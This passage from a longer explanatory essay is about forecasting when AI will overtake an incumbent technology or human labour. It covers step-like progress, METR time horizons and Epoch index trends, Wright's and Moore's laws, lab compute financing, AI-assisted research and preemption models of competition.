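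To test Step And Wait, Sood and colleagues recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year for 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. They held back the last five years of each record and tried to predict them with Step And Wait and eight other models, including three kinds of S-curve and an exponential curve, which a steady improvement rate produces. Step And Wait predicted those years better than the traditional curves. Moore's law, the best-known steady rate, didn't hold for every technology even within a single market.

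They also found that technologies with many past steps tend to improve in smaller steps, with shorter waits between them. This would make a mature technology easier to describe with a steady rate than a young one.

Part of the model's advantage may come from how the researchers recorded performance. They tracked the best product so far, so the record can't fall and stays flat in any year without a new best. It will therefore look like a staircase even if the underlying engineering progress is steady.

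### Is the next jump predictable?

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for jumps in 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For each measure, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the level that only the top 1% of each year's products reached, and tracked the highest such level so far. They counted an advance whenever this highest level rose by more than about 26% between one year on record and the next.

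The first analysis covered 29 hand-picked measures. About 78% of the bursts of progress lasted a single year. Over the three years starting with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement on average, compared with a third if growth had been steady. Some of this concentration is automatic, because each three-year period starts with a year chosen for its large gain. Gaps in the catalogue can also make several years of progress look like one jump.

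M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict advances in 204 measures. Their simplest model used four facts about the past, including how much the measure had recently improved and how long ago it last advanced. Advances occurred in 262 (11%) of the 2,393 cases they scored.

The predictions were no more accurate than giving that average, 11%, every time. Their Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, was 0.0980. Answering 11% every time would have scored very slightly better, at 0.0975, although nobody could have known the exact figure in advance. Adding twenty indicators about the products and manufacturers worsened the score to 0.1048.

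M'Hamdi and Jeong found that a long wait didn't make an advance more likely, once they allowed for slow changes in how often advances came. A component that hasn't improved for years isn't "due" for a jump. AI may be somewhat easier to predict, because a company that has finished training a model usually has a strong reason to release it soon.

### How jumps move the date

Suppose the incumbent performs six times as well as the newcomer and has stopped improving, while the newcomer's performance quadruples every year. If the growth is smooth, the crossover comes after ln(6) / ln(4) years, or 15.5 months.

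If the growth comes as one fourfold jump a year, the first jump isn't enough and the second puts the newcomer well ahead. The crossover therefore comes on the day of the second jump:

| How the newcomer improves | Months to crossover |
|---|---|
| Smoothly, fourfold a year | 15.5 |
| One fourfold jump a year, the next a month away | 13 |
| One fourfold jump a year, the next a year away | 24 |
| Fourfold jumps at random times, one a year on average | 20 (range 6 to 47) |
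| Twofold jumps at random times, two a year on average | 16 (range 7 to 32) |

The average growth rate is the same in every row. For the random jumps, the table gives the median and the range that contains the crossover four times out of five. With fourfold jumps, the chance that the second jump arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−t) × (1 + t). M'Hamdi and Jeong give the general version of this formula for a buyer who waits until improvements add up to a certain amount, though they don't fit it to their data.

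Jumps also change how much an error in the performance gap matters. If performance grows smoothly at fourfold a year, a gap of 4.1 takes about two weeks longer to close than a gap of 3.9. With one fourfold jump a year, it takes a whole year longer, because the first jump closes only the smaller gap. But a forecaster who put the gap at 5 when it was really 15 would still get the date right, since both gaps need two jumps.

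### How AI's pace has changed

The average pace of AI progress has also increased. METR's time horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but about every 131 days from 2023 onward. The logarithmic improvement rate therefore rose by half, from about 1.3 to 1.9 a year. The real change was probably larger, because the 2019–2025 average includes most of the faster period.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into a single scale of general ability, have also begun to rise faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

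An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change differently, putting a 90% acceleration of the index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizon in October 2024. The dates and sizes differ, but it's unlikely that both measures would have sped up in the same year just because of the tasks METR happened to choose.

A steady rate works when jumps are small and frequent, as they were in the index between September 2024 and June 2026. Twelve new records came about 53 days apart and added 2.2 points each on average, which is close to a smooth line.

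After that the record became much less regular. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no model had beaten it by the start of September, when the best score was almost three points below the trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about six points above the trend, or roughly five months early at 14 points a year. A forecaster could reasonably have suspected a slowdown in September and an acceleration in November.

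It's too soon to say that the trend has changed. Epoch's 90% range for a record-setting model in mid-November ran from about 164 to 174, so the new score was at the top of that range. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch recalculates the index. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had 154.0 points in the earlier analysis and 153.1 in September's.

Changes of pace are normal in information technology. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures of data storage, transmission and computing, five of which had records starting in the nineteenth century. Progress had sped up in all six, so a constant rate of improvement didn't fit any of them.

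Nagy and colleagues couldn't tell whether progress had sped up gradually or had switched once from a slower rate to a faster one. Both explanations fitted the past about equally well but led to very different forecasts. They also pointed out that a forecaster who allows for one switch has no obvious reason to rule out another. It's even harder to tell which explanation is right for AI, because there are only a few years of data.

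### When a rising score isn't a jump in ability

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100%, depending on the setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

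A test score can make a large jump like that while ability rises steadily. For each test in its index, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating the score to a model's general ability. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the score.

Suppose a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from 1% in March to 79% in November, with its odds of success growing by the same factor every month. At two-month intervals, its scores would have been 1%, 4%, 16%, 46% and 79%. Someone watching the score would have seen little change before July and then a sudden leap. To tell a real jump from steady growth like this, a forecaster can convert scores to odds, or check whether harder and easier tests moved at the same time.

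Scores also depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models than with the standard one. The standard scores are the fairer comparison with March. But if customers can use the adapted setup, the higher score may better indicate when AI will overtake the incumbent in practice.

Changing the tasks can also change the estimated rate of progress, even if the models stay the same. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Running the older models on the new tasks fixes this problem, because every point on the trend then comes from the same test.

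It's also hard to see a jump once a test is nearly saturated. A member of METR's staff gives an example on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months later, and METR first estimated its time horizon at about twelve hours. But the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

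The bottom of that interval is about where Opus 4.5 already was. At one doubling every 131 days, going from the bottom to the top would take about sixteen months. The test therefore couldn't show whether the new model was a huge improvement or hardly any.

This problem recurs because most AI tests saturate within one to three years. A forecaster who follows a single test will often have to replace it before the predicted crossover.

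### Which way have recent forecasts been wrong?

Most of the recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who writes about AI and had published several forecasts of his own, compared predictions with about eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

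| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | End of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| 97% on FrontierMath (Todd) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of three hours (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
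| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The forecasts of revenue and time horizons were wrong by months, while the researchers' forecast about mathematics was wrong by almost three decades. People could extend existing trends in revenue and time horizons, but for mathematics the researchers had to guess the performance gap, in effect how far AI was from a result it had never come close to.

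Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought a rise from 2% to 4% on a test was tiny, when it's closer in difficulty to a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

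Progress still surprised other forecasters in 2026. In January, the METR staff member writing on Planned Obsolescence forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as a fairly high estimate. After the Opus 4.6 result in February, they raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

But some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes an especially rapid rise to superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, and he thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

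The errors in the table are also less independent than they look, since the same acceleration explains most of them. They're a good reason to take the faster trend seriously, but a forecaster shouldn't move every date earlier. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and they were right.

### Widening the range

A forecaster can start with the crossover date that a steady rate gives, then vary the rate. METR's improvement rate rose by half, so it seems sensible to allow for another change of that size in either direction. In the earlier example, if the rate rose by half again, growth of fourfold a year would become eightfold. If it fell back by a third, growth would be about 2.5-fold. The crossover would then come after 10 or 23 months instead of 15.5. It's better to report both dates than to average them, since Todd's mistake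 was to take a midpoint between two trends.

If the newcomer improves in yearly jumps and each is eightfold, one jump closes the sixfold gap, so the crossover could come with the next release. If each jump is only 2.5-fold, closing the gap takes two jumps, and the crossover could be up to 24 months away. If the gap is also twice as large as the forecaster thought, closing it takes three jumps and up to 36 months.

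So the forecast changes from "15.5 months" to "any time between the next release and three years from now". The range reflects what the forecaster knows more accurately than the single figure does, and it shows which information would help most. For instance, learning that the next model is due in a month would bring the latest date in the range forward by eleven months. The range isn't a formal confidence interval, though, and randomly timed jumps could make the wait even longer.

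The adjustment for jumps can be much smaller when releases are frequent and each adds little. On the Epoch index, new records came less than two months apart on average until the summer of 2026. At that frequency, forecasters should worry more about whether the pace will change than about the jumps.

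## What happens to the forecast when labs' own spending sets the rate?

The crossover formula takes the improvement rate as given. But in AI, that rate depends partly on how much the frontier labs spend, and they spend partly because they expect AI to overtake human labour. A forecast that this will happen soon can attract investment that brings the date forward, while a pessimistic forecast can discourage investment and delay it. Anyone forecasting the crossover is therefore also forecasting investment.

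Long before AI labs existed, engineers and economists argued about a version of this problem, namely whether technologies get cheaper as time passes or as people make more of them.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls at a steady rate over time:

cost = B × e^(−m × t)

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on experience instead:

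cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units manufacturers have made so far, and B, m and w are constants. If w is 0.5, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 29%. To forecast the cost at a future date, a forecaster using Wright's law has to predict production up to then, while Moore's law requires only the date. If Wright's law holds, a government can also lower costs sooner by ordering more units.

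Sahal pointed out in 1979 why Wright's law and Moore's law are usually hard to tell apart. If total production grows at a steady logarithmic rate g, then under Wright's law the cost falls at a steady rate of w × g a year, which is Moore's law with m = w × g. With a w of 0.5 and production growing at 0.20 a year, costs fall at 0.10 a year, and the historical record fits both laws equally well.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that this is normal in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies by hindcasting, as Farmer and Lafond later did. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured w was close to m / g, as Sahal's argument implies.

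The laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes. If it jumps from 0.20 to 0.40 a year in the example above, costs keep falling at 0.10 under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, the rate rises gradually to 0.20, because x includes everything made before the jump. After five years it would be about 0.18. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases like this to determine which law is right.

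Cause and effect can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus:

rate of cost decline = a + b × (production growth)

production growth = d + ε × (rate of cost decline)

Here a is the progress that would happen anyway, b is the effect of experience, d is the rate at which demand would grow if costs stayed the same, and ε is how strongly buyers respond to lower costs. Suppose b is zero, so experience has no effect, and that a is 0.05, d is 0.10 and ε is 1. Costs then fall at 0.05 a year and production grows at 0.15. Someone who fitted Wright's law to these figures would get a w of 0.33 and conclude that each doubling of production cuts costs by about a fifth, even though production has no effect on costs in this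 example.

### What wartime production showed

The Second World War made it possible to separate the two laws, because American orders for weapons depended much more on the fighting than on prices. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Orders later levelled off and fell, so production didn't follow a steady exponential.

Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 vehicles a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. Economies of scale can't explain the continued fall, but experience and the passage of time both can. Lafond and colleagues therefore needed many products with different production histories to tell how much each contributed.

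They assembled three data sets, in which the time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in labour per unit across 152 records for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60% of the fall in unit costs across 523 military products, and 54% of the fall in contract prices. They concluded that experience and time mattered about equally.

The contract-price result is fragile, because the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend. They also had no monthly data on research spending, so some of the effect they attributed to experience may have come from research that expanded at the same time. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas AI labs release a new model every few months. The equal split can't be assumed to hold for AI, but the study is good evidence that a surge in demand can speed up progress and that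 some progress happens without one.

### A crossover date that depends on spending

For AI, the nearest equivalent of production is research compute, the computing power that labs use to train models and run experiments. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that AI's improvement rate is

k = 0.5 + 0.5 × g

where g is the logarithmic growth rate of research compute. The first 0.5 is progress that continues even if compute stops growing. Suppose also that the incumbent is ten times better today and has stopped improving, so the crossover comes after ln(10) / k years.

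For the same technology and performance gap, the crossover is 1.9 years away if compute quadruples every year (g = 1.39, k = 1.19), 2.7 years away if it doubles every year, and 4.6 years away if it stays flat.

A forecaster would also have trouble finding the right formula from past data, for the reason Sahal gave. If compute has quadrupled every year so far, k has always been 1.19. That record is consistent with the formula above, but also with the view that compute is irrelevant (k is always 1.19) and with the view that nothing else matters (k = 0.86 × g). The three views part ways only when compute growth changes:

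| Research compute from now on | Years to crossover if compute is irrelevant | If compute matters partly | If only compute growth matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruples every year | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Doubles every year | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Stays flat | 1.9 | 4.6 | Never |

Under a strict version of Wright's law, the crossover would come after almost ten years rather than never, because a lab with a constant supply of compute still gains experience.

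Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come close to the right-hand column. In their model, compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so METR's time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. They applied this to OpenAI's compute projections, in which growth slows. In one case, models that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. But the argument depends on both the time horizon and compute having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and when both grow at constant rates, it is impossible to tell from the data how much compute matters. Whitfill and colleagues describe their additional experimental evidence as limited.

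So far g has been a number the forecaster picks. To close the loop, suppose labs expand faster when progress is faster, as in the second of Nordhaus's equations:

g = 0.5 + 0.5 × k

Solving the two equations together gives a k of 1.0 and a crossover in 2.3 years. Now suppose investors become more cautious and the constant in the second equation falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This directly lowers k by 0.15. But slower progress then reduces spending further, which slows progress again, and k ends up 0.20 lower, at 0.8. The crossover is then 2.9 years away.

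The feedback multiplies any change by 1 / (1 − b × ε), where b is the effect of compute on progress and ε is the effect of progress on compute. Here the multiplier is 1.33. If b × ε reached one, there would be no steady rate, and progress and spending would push each other upward until the labs ran out of a resource such as chips or credit.

### How fast compute is growing

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the growth in compute comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

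Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for the growth in training compute. In the illustrative formula, the difference between four and six moves the crossover by about three months. Uncertainty about past growth therefore matters much less than uncertainty about whether the growth will continue and how much it contributes.

Labs also learn to get more from the same compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Estimates of its speed vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for new models that match older ones with less training compute. It finds reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the researchers consider the method quite unreliable.

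Much algorithmic progress depends on scale, so it doesn't all belong in the first 0.5 in the formula, the part that would continue without more spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain in efficiency at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so a lab with little compute gains much less from the same idea. Labs also need compute to test which ideas work. If they stopped expanding, algorithmic progress would probably slow down too.

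### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic's finances are the clearest example of investors funding compute based on expectations. In November 2025 it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan. Investors committed much of that money before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

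The largest piece is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and is repaid last. Investors clearly see a risk that Anthropic won't pay, but they accepted it in return for 8.5% interest.

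Anthropic's commitments have since grown far larger. Its November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Nolan reported in Fortune. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, the $895 billion in commitments would take 22 years to spend. It would take four years if spending doubled every year, and two and a half if spending grew at Anthropic's recent rate of fourfold a year. The commitments make sense only for a company that expects to grow very quickly for several more years.

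They don't show exactly what Anthropic expects, though. Its managers may think AI is about to overtake people at a large share of paid work, or the company may have more customers than it can serve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion this year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. A lab that can't meet demand would expand even if it had never thought about a crossover.

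### What could slow the loop

Epoch AI considers money unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders financed Anthropic's plan when the company was much smaller. Those lenders could become less willing to lend if revenue disappointed. Even then, progress would slow only some time after the bad financial news, because the labs could keep using the chips they already had and five-year leases would remain in force.

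Chips are a firmer limit. The labs have been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, a 20% share would grow to about 80% within five years, leaving them little room to increase it further.

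After that, the labs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. New capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the illustrative formula, slowing from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth would delay the crossover by only about half a year, from 1.9 years to 2.4.

To keep growing fourfold at that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion, or nearly 1% of world output. Spending that doubled annually would pass today's entire world output within seven years, so the growth has to slow unless AI greatly enlarges the economy first.

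Training time may reach a limit sooner. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, labs will reach nine months around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless labs compensated with more chips.

Energy limits the labs mainly through construction. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier, and the company expects more than ten by the end of 2027. A site needs land, permits and a large grid connection. Under Anthropic's plan, different developers are building five sites in parallel, which is faster than having one company develop them all. Even so, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

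This delay helps the forecaster, because money that investors commit today will mostly buy compute that starts running in about 2028, after the crossover in the 1.9-year example. For a crossover that close, construction already under way is a better guide to compute growth than the latest funding announcement. The main exception is compute that labs can rent from someone else. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI, and part of a second one. Such a deal moves compute from one lab to another, so it may bring forward the crossover for one company's products without changing the industry's pace much.

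Restrictions on a single model may not slow a lab much either. In August 2026, OpenAI put its Astra model under tighter security. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

### AI doing AI research

These limits all apply to a feedback loop driven by money. A second loop could run inside the labs if AI systems did enough of the research to speed up their own improvement. In the illustrative formula, this would raise the first 0.5, the part that doesn't need growing compute. With flat compute, doubling it to 1.0 would bring the crossover in 2.3 years instead of 4.6. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes no progress of this kind, so its long delays depend on AI not becoming a good researcher.

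By mid-August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. The median researcher there used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, rising to $2,400 by October. In its November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March.

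Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. High-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what agents do.

More work also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. OpenAI notes that compute may become a more important limit as AI removes the others. If that happens, the second loop will depend on the first, because the supply of chips will limit how much the AI researchers can do.

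*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once the horizon reached tens of hours. On the trend since 2023, the horizon should be about that long now. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in actual research. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, they give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI has measured internally and 41 times longer than Google has. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's recent pace. Some difference is expected because METR's tasks are tidier than real research, but this one is large.

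The overall pace of progress doesn't settle the question, because reasoning models have also raised that pace, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). On LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If coding agents explained Anthropic's acceleration, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time. A simpler explanation is that both companies learned to train reasoning models on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later.

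In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd similarly thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the evidence supports a modest increase in the rate better than a runaway one. A forecaster could reasonably include both as scenarios.

### Models the public hasn't seen

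Outsiders usually measure AI progress on released models, while the labs do their research with newer ones that can stay unreleased for months. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months in 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, which argues that holding back a release does not delay a model's use inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that safety tests timed for the public release come too late to catch dangers from internal use.

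The delay affects adoption and spending differently. Customers can adopt only the models they can buy, so released models are the right ones for predicting when adoption takes off. But a lab's managers decide how much to spend after seeing its best internal model. With k at 1.19, four months of progress improves performance by a factor of about 1.5. When the best public model is ten times worse than the incumbent, the lab may already have one that is less than seven times worse, and may be ordering chips on that basis.

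Even specialists can't fully correct for this from outside the labs. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review of Anthropic's assessment of how far AI was speeding up its research, draws partly on a confidential document that included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR has also published a graph of progress at Anthropic that includes unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew it with only the public models, and then with only the largest ones. dprkay thinks Mythos was a substantial jump followed by a moderate acceleration, but readers can't check this properly because METR could share hardly any of the underlying data.

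A change in the release delay distorts the measured improvement rate, while a constant delay doesn't, because it makes every point on the trend late by the same amount. If a lab went from holding models back for two months to holding them back for six over a year, its public models would show only eight months of progress in that year, and a forecaster would underestimate the logarithmic rate by a third. If the lab then returned to two months, its public models would show a sudden jump even though its research had moved at the same pace throughout.

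## Does competition intensify at the crossover or before it?

Benson and Magee expected firms to start competing for a new market around the time of the crossover. In AI, competition started earlier. Google's managers raised an internal alarm about ChatGPT in December 2022, about two years before AI became cheaper than a programmer for hour-long tasks. Investors had already been financing AI labs for years.

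Economists have several explanations for when competition intensifies. Depending on the explanation, a forecaster should watch the number of firms, the gap between the leading firms, or the profit firms expect from moving first.

### Many firms, then few

Utterback's account, in which the number of rivals falls after a dominant design appears, comes from work he published with William Abernathy in 1978. According to Murmann and Frenken, they argued that the dominant design shifts research effort from the product to the process of making it, which tends to favour large firms.

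Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, explains the pattern by arguing that larger firms profit more from innovation. Suppose a lab can spend $50 million to cut the cost of running its models by 10%. A lab with running costs of $1 billion a year recovers the money in six months, while one with running costs of $100 million a year needs five years. The large lab makes the improvement and lowers its costs further, and the small one eventually leaves the market.

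A shakeout is a sudden fall in the number of firms in an industry. In *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper lists cars, tyres, penicillin and television as extreme cases, and lasers as an exception. One of three explanations summarised in AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms* is that shakeouts follow a major invention that most firms fail to master. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* applies this explanation to American tyre makers, many of which went out of business in the 1920s. The data suggest that the cause was a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916, rather than car sales.

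None of these explanations requires the new product to overtake an older one, so they give no particular reason to expect a change at the crossover.

AI fits the pattern only loosely. New labs kept arriving for years, including OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. Some had already dropped out by 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and Amazon hired Adept's founders. But no dominant design has emerged. Chatbots came first, then coding agents, then agents that operate a computer, and the labs have cut prices throughout.

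### Rivals that are level

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race between two competitors who choose how hard to try as it unfolds. In the main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. One intuitive reason is that extra effort is most likely to change the winner when the two are level. A follower who is far behind has little to gain from trying, so the leader can relax. Later work, such as *Racing Under Uncertainty*, calls this the discouragement effect.

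In Harris and Vickers' result, how hard firms try depends on the gap between them. Suppose people are four times better than lab A's model at some task and five times better than lab B's. If both models become twice as good, the crossover gets much closer, but A is still ahead of B by 25%, so the result gives neither lab a reason to try harder. If B catches up with A, both should try harder, even if AI is still far behind people.

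A race can also end almost as soon as it starts. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that an arbitrarily small head start can make rivals give up if the follower can't leapfrog the leader. AI labs regularly leapfrog one another, which helps explain why so few of the large ones have given up.

### Why the first firm moves early

Preemption means acting earlier than would otherwise be most profitable, to keep a rival from acting first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a new technology as it gets cheaper. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) sets out the formulas, and an example with invented numbers shows how they work.

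Adopting the technology after t years costs 100e^(−0.2t), and the interest rate is 10%. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, 10 a year while it is the only adopter, and 4 a year once both firms have adopted.

The calculation starts with the second firm. If adopting currently costs C, waiting saves the firm 0.3C a year, because the cost falls at a rate of 0.2 and the firm keeps earning 10% interest on its money. Waiting also gives up earnings of 4 a year, so the second firm adopts when 0.3C falls to 4, which means a cost of 13.3. The cost reaches that level after ln(7.5) / 0.2, or about 10.1 years, regardless of when the first firm adopted.

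Suppose one firm knows that its rival will not adopt first. It forgoes 10 a year by waiting, so it adopts when 0.3C falls to 10. The cost is then 33.3, which it reaches after ln(3) / 0.2, or 5.5 years.

In today's money, this plan is worth 16.6 to the first firm and 9.7 to the second. Both would rather be first. If one plans to adopt after 5.5 years, the other can gain by adopting after 5.4, so the first does better to move to 5.3, and so on. The date stops moving only when being first is worth no more than being second. For a firm that goes first at time T, the value is

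100e^(−0.1T) − 100e^(−0.3T) − 21.9

The 21.9 is the present value of the earnings the first firm loses when the second arrives. Setting the whole expression equal to 9.7 gives a T of about 2.7 years.

| | First firm adopts | Its adoption cost | Value to first firm | Value to second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of preemption | 5.5 years | 33 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| Either firm can go first | 2.7 years | 59 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

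The threat that a rival will adopt first halves the wait before the first adoption and eliminates the advantage of being first. A forecaster who worked out when the technology would be worth adopting but ignored the rivalry would predict the first adoption almost three years later than it happens.

Tougher competition later makes the first firm adopt even sooner, because being second is worth less and firms will pay more to avoid it. If two adopters earned only 2 a year each, the first would adopt after 1.7 years and the second after 13.5.

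Preemption depends on a large gain from adopting first. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when this gain is small enough, both firms may adopt late and together, which can happen when they already profit from an older product. For example, with the same costs as before, each firm might start out earning 3.5 a year. One that adopts alone earns 5 and reduces its rival to 3, and two adopters earn 4 each. Both firms can then wait about 20 years and adopt at the same time. Neither gains by adopting earlier, even though a lone adopter would earn more for a while.

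Evidence for preemption in real markets is thin, and Hoppe notes that few empirical studies test the theoretical models directly. Hoppe cites a study of American daily newspapers' adoption of offset printing presses in the 1960s. In markets where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, which is consistent with rivalry speeding up adoption. But Hoppe also notes that in a sample of 50 markets, almost half the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average, so firms that rush to be first may be overestimating the value of being first.

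### When rivals wait for one another

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms know what the technology will earn. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000), by contrast, two firms consider starting research towards the same patent, whose value rises and falls unpredictably. Research costs K and can't be undone once started. Each firm that has started has a constant chance of success, h, and the first to succeed gets the patent's full value.

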